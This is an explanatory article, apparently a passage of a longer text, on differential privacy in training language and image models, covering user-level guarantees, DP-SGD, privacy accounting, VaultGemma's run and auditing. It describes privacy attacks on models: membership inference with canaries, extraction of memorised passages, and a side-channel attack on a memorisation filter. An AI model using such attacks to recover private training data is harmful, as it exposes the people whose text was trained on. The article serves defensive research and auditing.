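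The same survey notes that most papers on private synthetic text do not discuss the unit, which makes their results hard to compare. A developer who splits Wikipedia articles into paragraphs and counts each paragraph as a record has many more records than one who keeps articles whole. Each paragraph has less influence on the model than a whole article would, so the same ε reduces quality less, but the guarantee covers a paragraph instead of an article.

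In 2022, Brown and co-authors argued that the ideal unit would be the secret itself. In the sentence "My social security number is …", only the number needs protection. Nobody knows how to find the boundaries of every secret automatically, so this unit remains theoretical, but it shows a weakness of user-level privacy. If many people paste the same confidential document into a chatbot, removing any one person's data leaves the document in the dataset.

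### One message or all 200

Suppose Maria has written 200 messages to a customer-service chatbot, and 150 of them mention her diabetes. A company trains a model on all its users' messages with ε = 1 under replace-one adjacency and, to keep the arithmetic simple, δ = 0.

If the record is one message, the guarantee limits what anyone can learn about the contents of that message. An observer who initially thinks message 37 is equally likely to be a billing complaint or a delivery question can become at most 73% sure of either. But if the observer wants to know whether Maria has diabetes or asthma, the two possible datasets differ in 150 messages. The limit weakens with each extra record that differs, as a later section explains. Here it would allow the observer's odds to change by a factor of e¹⁵⁰, which is effectively no limit.

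If the record is everything Maria wrote, changing any number of her messages changes only one record. The observer can then be at most 73% sure that her messages describe diabetes, whether 150 of them mention it or only one does.

If 10,000 users each wrote 200 messages, the company has two million records at message level but only 10,000 at user level. A user-level record can also have far more influence on the model than a single message, so the company must either add more noise or limit what each person contributes.

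### Guarantees for a whole person

The simpler way to get a user-level guarantee is to cap the number of examples per person. The company might keep ten of Maria's messages, discard the other 190, and train with a message-level ε of 0.1. If all ten changed, the total privacy loss would be at most 1, so Maria has a user-level ε of 1. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) describes the general method, which is to keep at most k examples from each person, apply any example-level method, and multiply its ε by k.

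When δ is positive, the guarantee weakens quickly in the conversion from examples to users. In their 2023 guide, Ponomareva and colleagues give an example with a cap of 20 examples per user, and ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ for each example. The resulting user-level guarantee has ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is practically no guarantee. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (2021) likewise warns that relying on this general conversion badly harms a model's performance.

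A 2024 method by Charles and co-authors gives better figures by calculating how up to k examples from one user affect this kind of training. They suggest starting with k set to the median number of examples per user.

Alternatively, a developer can treat all of a person's data as one record throughout training. The training program computes the gradients of Maria's messages, averages them, and limits the length of the average. She then has the influence of one record, however many messages she wrote. Charles and co-authors found that this often worked better than capping when both methods got the same amount of computation. Its advantage was largest when users' data varied a lot, ε was small and more computation was available. But the program has to track who wrote each example at every step. According to the 2025 survey by Ponomareva and colleagues, none of the well-known private training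 libraries supports the method.

Both approaches depend on labels identifying who wrote each text. In practice these are usually account names, and one person may have two accounts or share one with a partner. Someone with two accounts under an account-level ε of 1 has a person-level ε of about 2. That loss is modest compared with the loss from choosing the message as the unit.

### Training on users' own devices

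Federated training suits user-level privacy because the data is already divided by person. A central server sends the current model to a group of phones, and each phone trains it briefly on its own messages, which stay on the phone. If the resulting change in the weights exceeds a set length, the phone scales it down before sending it to the server. The server adds up the changes, adds noise and updates the model. Because the limit applies to the total change from all the text on a phone, the record is a device, which stands in for its owner.

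Phones usually take part only when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network, so the server cannot choose a random sample of users. Developers therefore use methods that do not depend on random sampling. These methods correlate the noise across rounds so that later noise cancels some of the earlier noise.

Developers have used this approach to launch production language models for mobile keyboards. According to a 2025 survey by Ponomareva and colleagues, small language models can reach good quality with ε below 10 and even below 1. Production systems that train on phones can reliably handle only models with fewer than 100 million parameters, a tenth of VaultGemma's size, and some projects use models with under 10 million. For large language models, an ε of 1 or less is not practically achievable according to the survey, even when training in a data centre.

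These figures are for systems in which users trust the server to add the noise. If each phone added enough noise to protect its owner from the server as well, getting an equally clear signal would take roughly the square of the number of users. A project that works with 10,000 users and a trusted server would need about 100 million without one. The survey therefore calls user-level local privacy impractical for phones.

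### Text that belongs to several people

User-level methods usually assume that each example belongs to one person, but an email belongs to at least two. Suppose Alice writes, "Hi Bob, I hope your recovery from surgery is going well." If the developer attributes each email to its sender, Bob's user-level guarantee does not cover this one, although the sensitive information is about him.

Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, instead attribute each example to everyone involved, such as the sender and all recipients of an email. They call two datasets neighbours if they differ only in the contents of examples involving one person. This protects Bob even if every email he sent or received mentions his surgery.

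The method does not hide who wrote to whom, because neighbouring datasets have the same pattern of senders and recipients. A stronger guarantee would compare the dataset with one from which Bob and all his emails had been removed. Ganesh and colleagues rejected this as impractical, because existing algorithms for it would not scale even to modest language models. They think realistic attacks on their weaker version are unlikely, but leave the question open.

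Under shared ownership, a developer cannot simply average each person's gradients, because the same email would appear in several people's averages. Limiting the number of training emails per person is also harder. The paper's example has five emails, shared by Alice and Bob; Alice, Bob and Carol; Bob and Dave; Bob and Carol; and Carol and Dave. Suppose each person may appear in at most two training emails. Bob appears in four of the five, so the developer must drop at least two of his and can keep at most three emails in total.

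With millions of examples, finding the largest permitted selection is computationally intractable in general. Ganesh and colleagues use a procedure that goes through the examples from those that involve the fewest people to those that involve the most, and keeps each one unless it would put somebody over the limit. They tested it on 1.9 million scientific abstracts, attributing each to all the paper's authors. With a limit of two abstracts per author, the procedure kept 370,019, against 374,663 for the best possible selection. With a limit of three, it kept 475,831 out of a possible 482,128.

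So the procedure is nearly optimal, but the limits themselves discard most of the data, more than 70% at three abstracts per author. Using some of the remaining abstracts more than once, up to each author's limit, raised the total to 651,409. This improved the results at every ε tested, because a larger dataset allows less noise.

The selection also favours papers with few authors, and in this collection papers with many authors made better training data. A model trained with the same noise on an equal number of random abstracts, chosen without respecting the limits, was clearly better. The difference was about as large as the effect of cutting ε by a factor of 1.4 or more.

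The model was BERT-Tiny, a very small model that fills in missing words, and ε ranged from 4 to 64. To imitate a developer with more computing power, the researchers calculated the noise for batches of 131,072 or 262,144 examples but trained on batches of at most 65,536. The results are therefore estimates of what a larger run would achieve, and they show little about models that write long passages.

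### VaultGemma's record

Google trained VaultGemma on 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles, the same data it had used for the non-private Gemma 2 27B. It split long documents into sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 760 words, and packed several short documents into one sequence. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on the model, gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one such sequence, under zero-out adjacency.

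The guarantee therefore compares the real training data with a copy in which one sequence is blank. If someone already knows that a sequence is in the data, the replace-one guarantee limits what they can learn from the model about its contents, with ε at most 4 and δ at most 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A novel of 100,000 tokens fills about 98 sequences, each a separate record of about three pages. The guarantee of ε = 2 covers any one of these records. It does not cover the plot, the characters' names or a sentence that recurs in every chapter, because removing one sequence leaves the other 97 in the dataset.

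Short documents are better protected. About five forum posts of 200 tokens fit into one sequence, and blanking that sequence removes all five, so a post that lies entirely inside it gets the full guarantee. But if the program lays documents end to end and cuts every 1,024 tokens, about one 200-token post in five straddles a boundary and is spread over two records.

Packing also makes it hard to turn the sequence-level guarantee into one for documents. If the program lays documents end to end, deleting one moves every later cut, so all the sequences after it change. The conversion works only if a blank of the same length replaces the document. Partly for such reasons, Ponomareva and colleagues advise developers who use standard private fine-tuning software to switch packing off, since it can change the unit of privacy without the developer noticing. Google's report avoids that mistake by defining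 the record after packing, but such a record may be a third of an essay or five unrelated posts.

The same document can also occur more than once. Google sampled documents from its sources in proportion to quality weights, and could pick the same one up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. The guarantee applies to each resulting sequence separately, so if a post was included seven times, blanking one copy leaves the other six in the training data.

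The unit also determines the number of records n, and δ should be far below 1/n. Thirteen trillion tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so 1/n is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. VaultGemma's δ is slightly larger than 1/n. For the reason given earlier, this is less alarming because VaultGemma uses Gaussian noise.

The protection for someone like Maria depends on where her text ended up. If she wrote 200 messages of 50 tokens and they all appear on one page, they fill about ten sequences. If they are scattered over 200 forum threads, they could lie in 200 different sequences, and ε = 2 would apply to each sequence separately. A user-level guarantee would have required Google to know who wrote each of 13 trillion tokens. Web pages rarely include that information, and even perfect author labels would not protect people whom others write about.

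## Training a generative model under the definition

Once a developer has decided what counts as a record, the training procedure has to satisfy the definition for records of that kind. The mechanism is the whole training run, and its output is the final weights. The inequality covers every possible set of weights, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker downloads the model and inspects every weight.

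The standard way to train a model under the definition is still differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which limits each record's gradient during training. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues presented it in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), and Google used it for VaultGemma. The paper also explains why it does not work to train a model as usual and add noise only to the finished weights. Nobody has a useful limit on how far one record can move the final weights of a neural network, so the noise would have to cover the worst case, and that much noise would ruin the model.

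The guarantee covers only what this algorithm processes. VaultGemma's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, came from earlier Gemma models, and *VaultGemma* describes it as non-private.

### One step of DP-SGD

Each step of the algorithm works as follows.

1. Go through the training data and put each record in the batch with probability q, independently of all the others.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss separately for each record in the batch.
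3. Clip each gradient to length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its Euclidean length.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add to every coordinate of the sum an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by the expected batch size and use the result to update the weights.

Gradients have no natural size limit, so clipping imposes one, C. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.3 stays as it is. Adding or blanking any record then changes the sum by at most C. Many ordinary training programs also clip, but they usually clip the average over the batch, which doesn't protect privacy because one very large gradient could still determine the direction of that average. DP-SGD has to clip each gradient before adding them up, which takes extra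 computation and memory because ordinary training computes only the total, not the separate gradients.

As with the cap on salaries, a lower C requires less noise but distorts the average more.

Gaussian noise suits this purpose better than Laplace noise because it only has to scale with the Euclidean length of the change, which clipping limits to C. Laplace noise has to scale with the sum of the absolute changes, which can reach √(10⁹) × C, or about 31,600 C, for a model with a billion weights.

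The update needs no further protection because it uses only the noisy sum. The developer can feed that sum into any standard optimiser. The program has to add fresh noise at every step, though, because each step uses the data again.

### Adding up the privacy loss

Composition is the rule for adding up the privacy loss of several computations on the same data. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) proves its simplest form. Suppose a data holder runs k mechanisms with independent noise and guarantees ε₁ to ε_k, and publishes all the outputs. The probability of a given list of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities. The ratio between neighbouring datasets is therefore the product of k ratios, each at most e^(ε_j), so it is at most e^(ε₁ + … + ε_k), and the combined guarantee is the sum of the ε values. This remains true when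 each computation depends on the results of the previous ones, as it does in training.

Simple addition quickly makes a guarantee useless. Ten thousand steps at ε = 0.02 each come to a total of 200.

Under pure differential privacy, no general rule can improve on this total, but the worst case behind it almost never occurs. In Steinke's example, a data holder publishes k numbers with Laplace noise, and one person's record raises every true value by 1. The ratio reaches its maximum only if all k noise draws are positive, which happens with probability 2^(−k). With 100 numbers, that is less than one in 10³⁰. A small δ lets the developer exclude such events from the guarantee.

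To bound the total privacy loss of training, the developer needs to know how the loss varies from run to run. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the true dataset and its probability under the neighbouring one. Pure differential privacy keeps this logarithm between −ε and ε. The loss is random because it depends on the noise, and it is negative when the noise makes the output more likely under the neighbouring dataset. Losses from successive steps add up, but some of them cancel. For one Gaussian release in which the record contributes a gradient of length C and the noise has standard deviation σC, the loss follows a bell curve with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. After k such releases, the mean is k/(2σ²), but the standard deviation is only √k/σ. When σ is large compared with √k, the standard deviation dominates, so the total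 grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

Random sampling reduces the loss further. In any one step, a record has only a probability q of being in the batch, and otherwise the step does not touch it. If a step has a guarantee of ε when it uses the record, then

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ (1 − q) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + q × e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

so the largest possible factor falls from e^ε to 1 + q(e^ε − 1). With ε = 1 and q = 1%, the new ε is about 0.017. The gain depends on keeping the make-up of the batches secret. If the developer published a list of which records were in which batch, it would disappear.

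A privacy accountant is a program that combines all this. It takes the noise multiplier, the sampling probability, the number of steps and a value of δ, and computes an ε that provably holds for the whole run. Developers also use it in reverse, to find the smallest noise multiplier that meets a target ε. Abadi and colleagues built an early one, the moments accountant, which tracks statistical moments of the privacy loss. In their example, training runs for 10,000 steps that each sample 1% of the data, with a noise multiplier of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Adding up the guarantees of the steps would give an ε of about 220. The best general composition theorem available at the time gave 9.34. The moments accountant gave 1.26 for the same algorithm with the same noise, which showed that the model was more private than earlier proofs could establish.

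Newer accountants, including the one Google used for VaultGemma, compute the full privacy loss distribution numerically and usually give an even lower ε.

### Random batches in the proof and in the program

Poisson sampling puts each record in each batch independently. It makes the proof manageable, but few programs use it. Most shuffle the data, cut it into batches of equal size and go through them in order. Abadi and colleagues also shuffled their data in 2016, and wrote that they assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". According to *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), shuffling is popular partly because developers can add privacy to an existing training program without redesigning it.

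*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the difference between Poisson sampling and shuffling, which developers had treated as harmless for years, can be large. For a single pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with a noise multiplier of 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. The shuffling figure is almost the same as for batches in a fixed order that everyone knows. A developer who shuffled the data but reported the Poisson figure would understate ε by a factor of more than five. With a noise multiplier of 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

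Their proof uses a simple dataset in which every gradient is a single number. Each ordinary record contributes −1, and the target record contributes +1, or 0 if it is blank. With shuffled batches of size b, every batch adds up to −b except the target's, which adds up to −b + 2, or −b + 1 if the target is blank. An attacker who knows the ordinary records can look for the batch with a different sum and check the size of the difference. When there is little noise, shuffling hardly hides which step used the target. Poisson sampling includes each record independently of the others, so the ordinary records carry no information about which steps used the target.

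The result means that the reported ε is not a proven limit for shuffled models. It does not show that they leak more in practice, because the dataset is a worst case unlike any real training data.

Actual Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, but AI accelerators work best, and in some cases only work, with inputs of a fixed size. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, solved this with truncated Poisson sampling. The developer sets a maximum batch size B somewhat above the expected size. The program pads smaller batches with zero-weight dummy records and drops records at random from larger ones until B remain.

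Dropping records departs slightly from the process in the proof, which weakens the guarantee. If Ψ is the probability that a batch exceeds B, then δ increases by at most T × (1 + e^ε) × Ψ over T steps. The developer can make this increase as small as necessary by raising B.

Researchers tested the method on a dataset of 46 million online advertisements, training models to predict which ones people click. At the same noise multiplier, truncated Poisson sampling gave models about as good as shuffling did. When each method had to meet the same ε with correct accounting, Poisson sampling did better at low values of ε. At high values, shuffling did slightly better because Poisson sampling needs more noise there. Under Poisson sampling, some records never enter any batch, about 37% of them when the run processes as many examples as the dataset contains.

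*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* proves that, in a single pass over the data, DP-SGD cannot keep the strongest attacker close to random guessing in the worst case if the noise multiplier is below a certain threshold. This threshold is the same for shuffling and Poisson sampling up to a constant factor.

Programs can also depart from the proof at the division in step 6. If a program divides the noisy sum by the actual number of records in the batch, it also divides the noise by that number. In a model with a billion weights, an attacker has a billion samples of the noise. An attacker who knows the other records can then measure the noise's spread to within about 0.002%, which is enough to tell a batch of 512 from a batch of 513. Chua and colleagues therefore insist on dividing by the target batch size, which is fixed in advance.

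Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, argue that dividing by the expected batch size can also weaken the guarantee, because that size is q times the number of records, which differs between neighbouring datasets under add-or-remove adjacency. In one of their single-step calculations, an attacker who correctly identifies half the members would wrongly identify fewer than 20% of non-members as members, where the usual analysis predicts more than 40%. They also attacked four published implementations, three of which rely on Meta's Opacus library, and in all four they measured more leakage than the claimed guarantee allows. They used small datasets because exact tests on large ones would take too much computation, and the effect of a changed divisor shrinks as the dataset grows. Zero-out adjacency, which Google used for VaultGemma, avoids the problem with the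 expected size because both datasets have the same number of records.

Privacy accounting also assumes that the attacker sees the noisy sum from every step, although the developer normally publishes only the final weights. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Annamalai showing that, for Poisson sampling, hiding the intermediate steps does not improve the guarantee in general.

### VaultGemma's training run

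Google's engineers first loaded VaultGemma's data in uniform batches. They then switched to Poisson sampling to get the best guarantee with the least noise, and used a truncated version of it to keep the batch size fixed, according to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*. The first four rows of the table come from Google. The others are calculated from those rows and from the 12.7 billion sequences that 13 trillion tokens would fill.

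| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Training steps | 100,000 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| Guarantee | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Chance that a given sequence is in a given batch | about 1 in 24,500 |
| Average number of times a sequence is used | about 4.1 |
| Sequences never used | about 1.7%, or 215 million |

A noise multiplier of 0.614 is low, and most of the protection comes from the random sampling. For batches in a fixed, known order, an exact formula from Chua and colleagues gives ε of about 25 with the same noise, the same δ and four passes over the data. That would allow one sequence to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of around 100 billion, whereas VaultGemma's guarantee allows a factor of 7.4.

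Truncation has little effect on δ. Google trained on 2,048 chips, each of which processed four sequences at a time, and combined 64 such rounds into each update. Each batch can therefore hold 2,048 × 4 × 64 = 524,288 sequences. That is 6,299 more than the expected batch, so on average only 1.2% of the places go unused. The Poisson batch size has a standard deviation of about 720, so a batch overflows only when it is almost nine standard deviations above average, which has a probability of around 10⁻¹⁸ per step. By the formula above, truncation adds about 10⁻¹² to δ over the whole run, which is about 1% of the total.

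The batch is enormous because of how privacy noise behaves in a large model. The noise in each coordinate of the sum has a standard deviation of 0.614 C. Dividing by the batch size of 517,989 leaves 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ C per coordinate, which sounds negligible. But the model has about a billion weights, and the length of a random vector grows with the square root of the number of its coordinates:

0.614 C / 517,989 × √(10⁹) ≈ 0.04 C

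The average of the clipped gradients has length at most C, because each clipped gradient does. It is usually much shorter, since gradients from different texts point in different directions. Noise of length 0.04 C can still leave a usable signal. The next table shows the same calculation for smaller batches with the same noise multiplier.

| Batch size | Length of the noise on the average gradient |
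|---|---|
| 512 | 38 C |
| 8,192 | 2.4 C |
| 65,536 | 0.30 C |
| 517,989 | 0.04 C |

At a batch size of 512, which would be normal in ordinary training, the noise would be at least 38 times as long as the signal. Smaller batches would allow a somewhat lower noise multiplier for the same ε, because each sequence would be used less often. But making up for a batch a thousand times smaller would take a multiplier a thousand times lower, which would be too low to give the same ε.

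Comparing the length of the noise with that of the signal somewhat overstates the harm the noise does. The noise points in a random direction at each step, so part of it cancels out over many steps, while the useful part of the gradient keeps pointing in roughly the same direction. Training can still make slow progress when the noise is longer than the signal, but every extra step weakens the privacy guarantee.

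Privacy noise is also more than twenty times as large as the ordinary randomness in training, which comes from the choice of sequences in each batch and shifts the average clipped gradient by at most about C/√517,989, or 0.0014 C. Google's engineers relied on this when they planned the run, and assumed that the ratio of noise to batch size would largely determine how well the model learned.

They also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens and used the saved computation for larger batches. For clipping and noise, they used JAX-Privacy, a Google software library for building and auditing private models (Balle and McKenna, 2025, *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*). Each of the 64 rounds adds a share of the Gaussian noise, so that the shares add up to the required total.

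Small models also need huge batches. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that even BertTiny, the very small model from the shared-ownership experiments, required an expected batch of about 283,000. The paper describes private training from scratch as infeasible at the scale it needed and uses VaultGemma as a reference point instead.

### Image generators

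Most current image generators are diffusion models. To train one, a program takes a training image, adds a random amount of noise to it, and adjusts the network so that it gets better at recovering the clean image. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it in many small steps. This noise is part of the method and is not added for privacy.

DP-SGD also works for diffusion models, but the training loss for an image depends heavily on how much noise the program added to it, so a gradient from a single noise level is unreliable. Ordinary training averages out this variation over a very large number of steps. In private training, each step adds to the privacy loss, so the developer wants few steps with a reliable gradient in each.

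Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models*, proposed a remedy called noise multiplicity. The program makes K noisy versions of the same image, averages the loss over them, and clips the gradient of that average. The variance of the loss estimate falls in proportion to 1/K. The privacy guarantee stays the same because the image still contributes a single gradient of length at most C. If the program clipped the K gradients separately and added them, one image could change the sum by K × C, and the noise added for privacy would have to grow to match. Averaging first improves quality but takes about K times as much computation per image.

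The gain levels off at around K = 32, according to *Implementing Adaptations for Vision AutoRegressive Model* (2025). *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) used 128 samples per image, varied the images with random flips and crops, and scaled the method up from models with at most 1.8 million parameters to one with 80 million.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Dockhorn and colleagues reached a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 23.4 at ε = 1, against 56.2 for the best earlier method. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. A classifier they trained only on generated digits got 95.3% of real digits right, up from 81.5% with the best earlier generator. This was about as good as a classifier that other researchers had trained privately on the real digits, which is a strong result for anyone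 who wants to share a useful dataset without sharing the original. But small grey digits are about the easiest images to generate, and private training still needed batches of 4,096 images from a dataset of 60,000.

For more complex images, researchers have largely stopped training from scratch. They take a model pretrained on public images and fine-tune it on the private ones with DP-SGD. The survey by Ponomareva and colleagues concludes that training private diffusion models on private data alone remains largely impractical.

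Fine-tuning also lets developers update fewer weights, which reduces the noise. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights trained, so updating 1% of them makes it a tenth as long. Some methods train only the attention layers, and others train small added matrices (LoRA). *DP-SAPF* (2026) instead selects which parameters of a public model to fine-tune by how much they matter for the target images.

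A fine-tuned model's guarantee covers only the private images, or private text for a language model, and does not protect people whose data was in the public collection. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, which is why Google applied differential privacy from the start of training.

### Auditing a trained model

A privacy proof covers the algorithm, but the program that implements it may contain errors or differ from the algorithm in ways its developers missed. Privacy auditing tests the program by attacking it.

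The auditor writes a set of test records, known as canaries, puts a random half of them into the training data and holds back the rest. After training, the auditor runs a membership inference attack on all of them and counts how often it is right. The limit on membership tests given earlier, rearranged, turns this into a lower bound on the true ε:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

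Suppose the attack detects 75% of the inserted canaries and wrongly flags 25% of those left out. With a negligible δ, ε must be at least ln 3, or about 1.1, so a developer's claim of ε = 0.5 would be false.

The rates come from a sample, so the auditor has to allow for sampling error. Suppose the attack perfectly separates 3,000 canaries inserted in the training data from 3,000 that were left out. At 95% confidence, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.1%, and its actual true positive rate as low as 99.9%. The auditor can then conclude only that ε is at least about 6.9, even if the real value is infinite.

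Auditors used to train the model again and again, with and without one canary, because each run gave them only one observation. An exact analysis of this type could take thousands of runs. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes the change that made auditing practical, which was to insert many independent canaries into one run and treat each as a separate test. Auditors can then test the model that the developer intends to release.

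The choice of canary has a large effect on the result of an audit. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds in Gemma 3 models fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron. The older kinds included strings of random tokens, real emails held back from training, and template sentences with an invented name, address and phone number. The paper also tests imaginary Enron emails that a language model wrote at a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. These emails were strange enough to leave a clear trace in training, but close enough to normal text for the Gemma models to learn them.

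In one experiment, they trained the one-billion-parameter model using DP-SGD with almost no noise (a multiplier of 1/256) until it predicted new emails about as well as a model trained without privacy. They measured leakage by μ, where the attacker's task is as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. They treated values above 1.35 as worrying, a threshold that corresponds to the 75% and 25% rates in the example above. Only the new canaries revealed leakage above that threshold. An auditor using any of the older ones would have found no worrying leakage, although the model's formal guarantee was worthless, with μ in the hundreds even on favourable assumptions.

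The experiment also gives some support to the view that a weak guarantee can be better than none. When training stopped after about half as many steps, the same tiny amount of noise brought the attack below the threshold for every kind of canary except some of the new ones. The noise gave this protection even though the formal guarantee was still meaningless at that point.

The lower bound from a successful audit holds whatever method the attacker used. After a failed audit, the auditor cannot tell whether the model is private, the canaries were badly chosen, the attack was weak or the sample was too small. Mitchell and colleagues call low measured leakage "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for privacy, and recommend using formal methods such as DP-SGD alongside auditing.

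Audits are weakest for training runs like VaultGemma's. Even the strongest attack by Pradhan and colleagues, which set the target's gradient directly, became less effective as the probability of sampling the target fell. In VaultGemma's run, a canary would have entered about one batch in 24,500 and shared it with half a million other sequences. Google tested the finished model by prompting it with the first 50 tokens of passages from about a million training samples, and detected no memorised continuations. This tests for extraction, which is harder than membership inference, and covers less than one in 10,000 of the training sequences. The result is consistent with the guarantee of ε ≤ 2, but the guarantee depends on the proof and on Google having implemented the algorithm correctly.

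## Post-processing: from private weights to generated text

The guarantee from private training covers a model's weights, but most people see only the text that the model generates. The guarantee extends to that text through a property called post-processing. If a mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, and f is any function, random or not, that works on M's output without using the private data again, then running M and applying f to the result is differentially private with the same ε and δ.

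Dwork and Roth prove this in a few lines. Suppose first that f makes no random choices. Take any set S of final results, and let T be the set of all weights that f turns into a result in S. The final result is in S exactly when the weights are in T, so

Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε × Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

The middle step applies the definition of differential privacy to T, which is valid because the definition holds for every set of outputs. If f makes random choices, we can treat them as all made in advance. f is deterministic once these choices are fixed, so the inequality holds for each possible list of choices and therefore for the average over all of them.

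The same f appears on both sides of the inequality, so a developer can check whether a later step is safe by asking whether it would run in exactly the same way if the record had never been in the dataset. Prompting by an attacker who knows a lot about Alice passes this test, because the attacker's knowledge doesn't depend on whether her record was in the training data.

### What the guarantee covers after training

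For a language model, f might load the weights, take a prompt and sample a reply at some temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. It might also be a program that sends a million prompts, choosing each one after reading the earlier replies, and returns the whole list of replies. For VaultGemma, ε is at most 2 for the entire list, because the replies come from the weights alone. The hospital in the earlier example lost some privacy with each new count because it went back to the patients' records every time.

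The guarantee holds even if the weights are published. It also holds after compression, such as rounding each weight to fewer bits, and after distillation, which trains a second model to imitate the first. Ponomareva and colleagues note that it also covers every checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, from a DP-SGD run.

Fine-tuning on unrelated text does not weaken the original records' protection. The new text gets no protection unless the developer also fine-tunes with differential privacy.

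These procedures preserve the privacy guarantee only if they do not use the private text. A developer uses the private corpus again if they distil a model by prompting it with openings from that corpus, or if they use private passages to decide how to round the weights.

### The probability of one output

Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* explains the guarantee informally: the response to any query will be statistically similar to that of a model that never trained on the sequence in question. To make this exact, let S be the set of all replies that contain a particular string. Post-processing then gives

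Pr[the model writes the string] ≤ e^ε × Pr[it would write the string without the record] + δ

Suppose one training sequence contains a ten-digit account number that a bank generated at random, and the number appears nowhere else. A model trained without that sequence can only guess, so a ten-digit reply matches the number with probability 10⁻¹⁰. At VaultGemma's ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the limit for a model trained with the sequence is

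7.39 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one in 1.2 billion. The table gives the same calculation for other outputs. Its last row uses the second form of the inequality, given earlier for membership tests.

| Output | Probability without the record | Highest probability with the record |
|---|---|---|
| A random 16-digit number | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A random ten-digit number | 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
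| A random four-digit PIN | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| A fairly unlikely guess | 1% | 7.4% |
| A plausible guess | 20% | 89% |

The guarantee protects secrets that nobody could guess much better than those a model could partly guess. If a model would name someone's employer correctly one time in five from general knowledge, adding a single record to its training data could make it correct almost every time without violating the guarantee.

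For the 16-digit number, nearly all of the limit comes from δ. The same training run also satisfies a pair with a larger ε and a smaller δ, which would give a lower limit.

If an attacker collects a million ten-digit replies from a model trained without the sequence, the account number is among them with probability at most one in 10,000. For a model trained with the sequence, the limit is 7.4 in 10,000. More queries raise the attacker's chances, just as more guesses would, but the chances are never more than 7.4 times those from the same number of guesses, apart from δ.

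These probabilities include the randomness of both training and sampling, so they are averages over all the models that the training run could have produced. Google published only one. The risk that it is unusually bad can be bounded by considering all weights with which the model writes the account number at least 1% of the time after a given prompt. Without the record, the chance that training produces such weights is at most 1 in 100 million, because otherwise the average would exceed 10⁻¹⁰. With the record, the chance is at most about 1 in 13.5 million.

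The calculation assumes that the string occurs in only one record, and the limit loosens quickly as more records contain it. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi got VaultGemma to reproduce 7.6% of a set of passages that each occur at least five times in a public text collection.

### Using the private data again

Suppose a company trains a model with differential privacy on its customers' messages and then fine-tunes it on the same messages without differential privacy. The fine-tuned model has no differential privacy guarantee for any finite ε. If the company instead fine-tunes privately with ε = 1 after training with ε = 2, the total privacy loss is at most 3.

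The same problem arises with retrieval, in which a chatbot searches the private messages and copies relevant ones into its prompt. The chatbot can then quote a customer's message word for word, no matter how privately the company trained the weights.

Filters that stop a model from repeating its training text also break the condition, although developers add them to protect privacy. Such a filter compares each new token with the training data and substitutes another token if the output would match a stored passage. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed how to use such a filter to attack privacy. To test whether the text ABCD is in the data, the attacker writes it several times in the prompt and ends with ABC. Any capable model continues the pattern with D, so if another token appears, the filter has almost certainly blocked D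 because ABCD is in the data.

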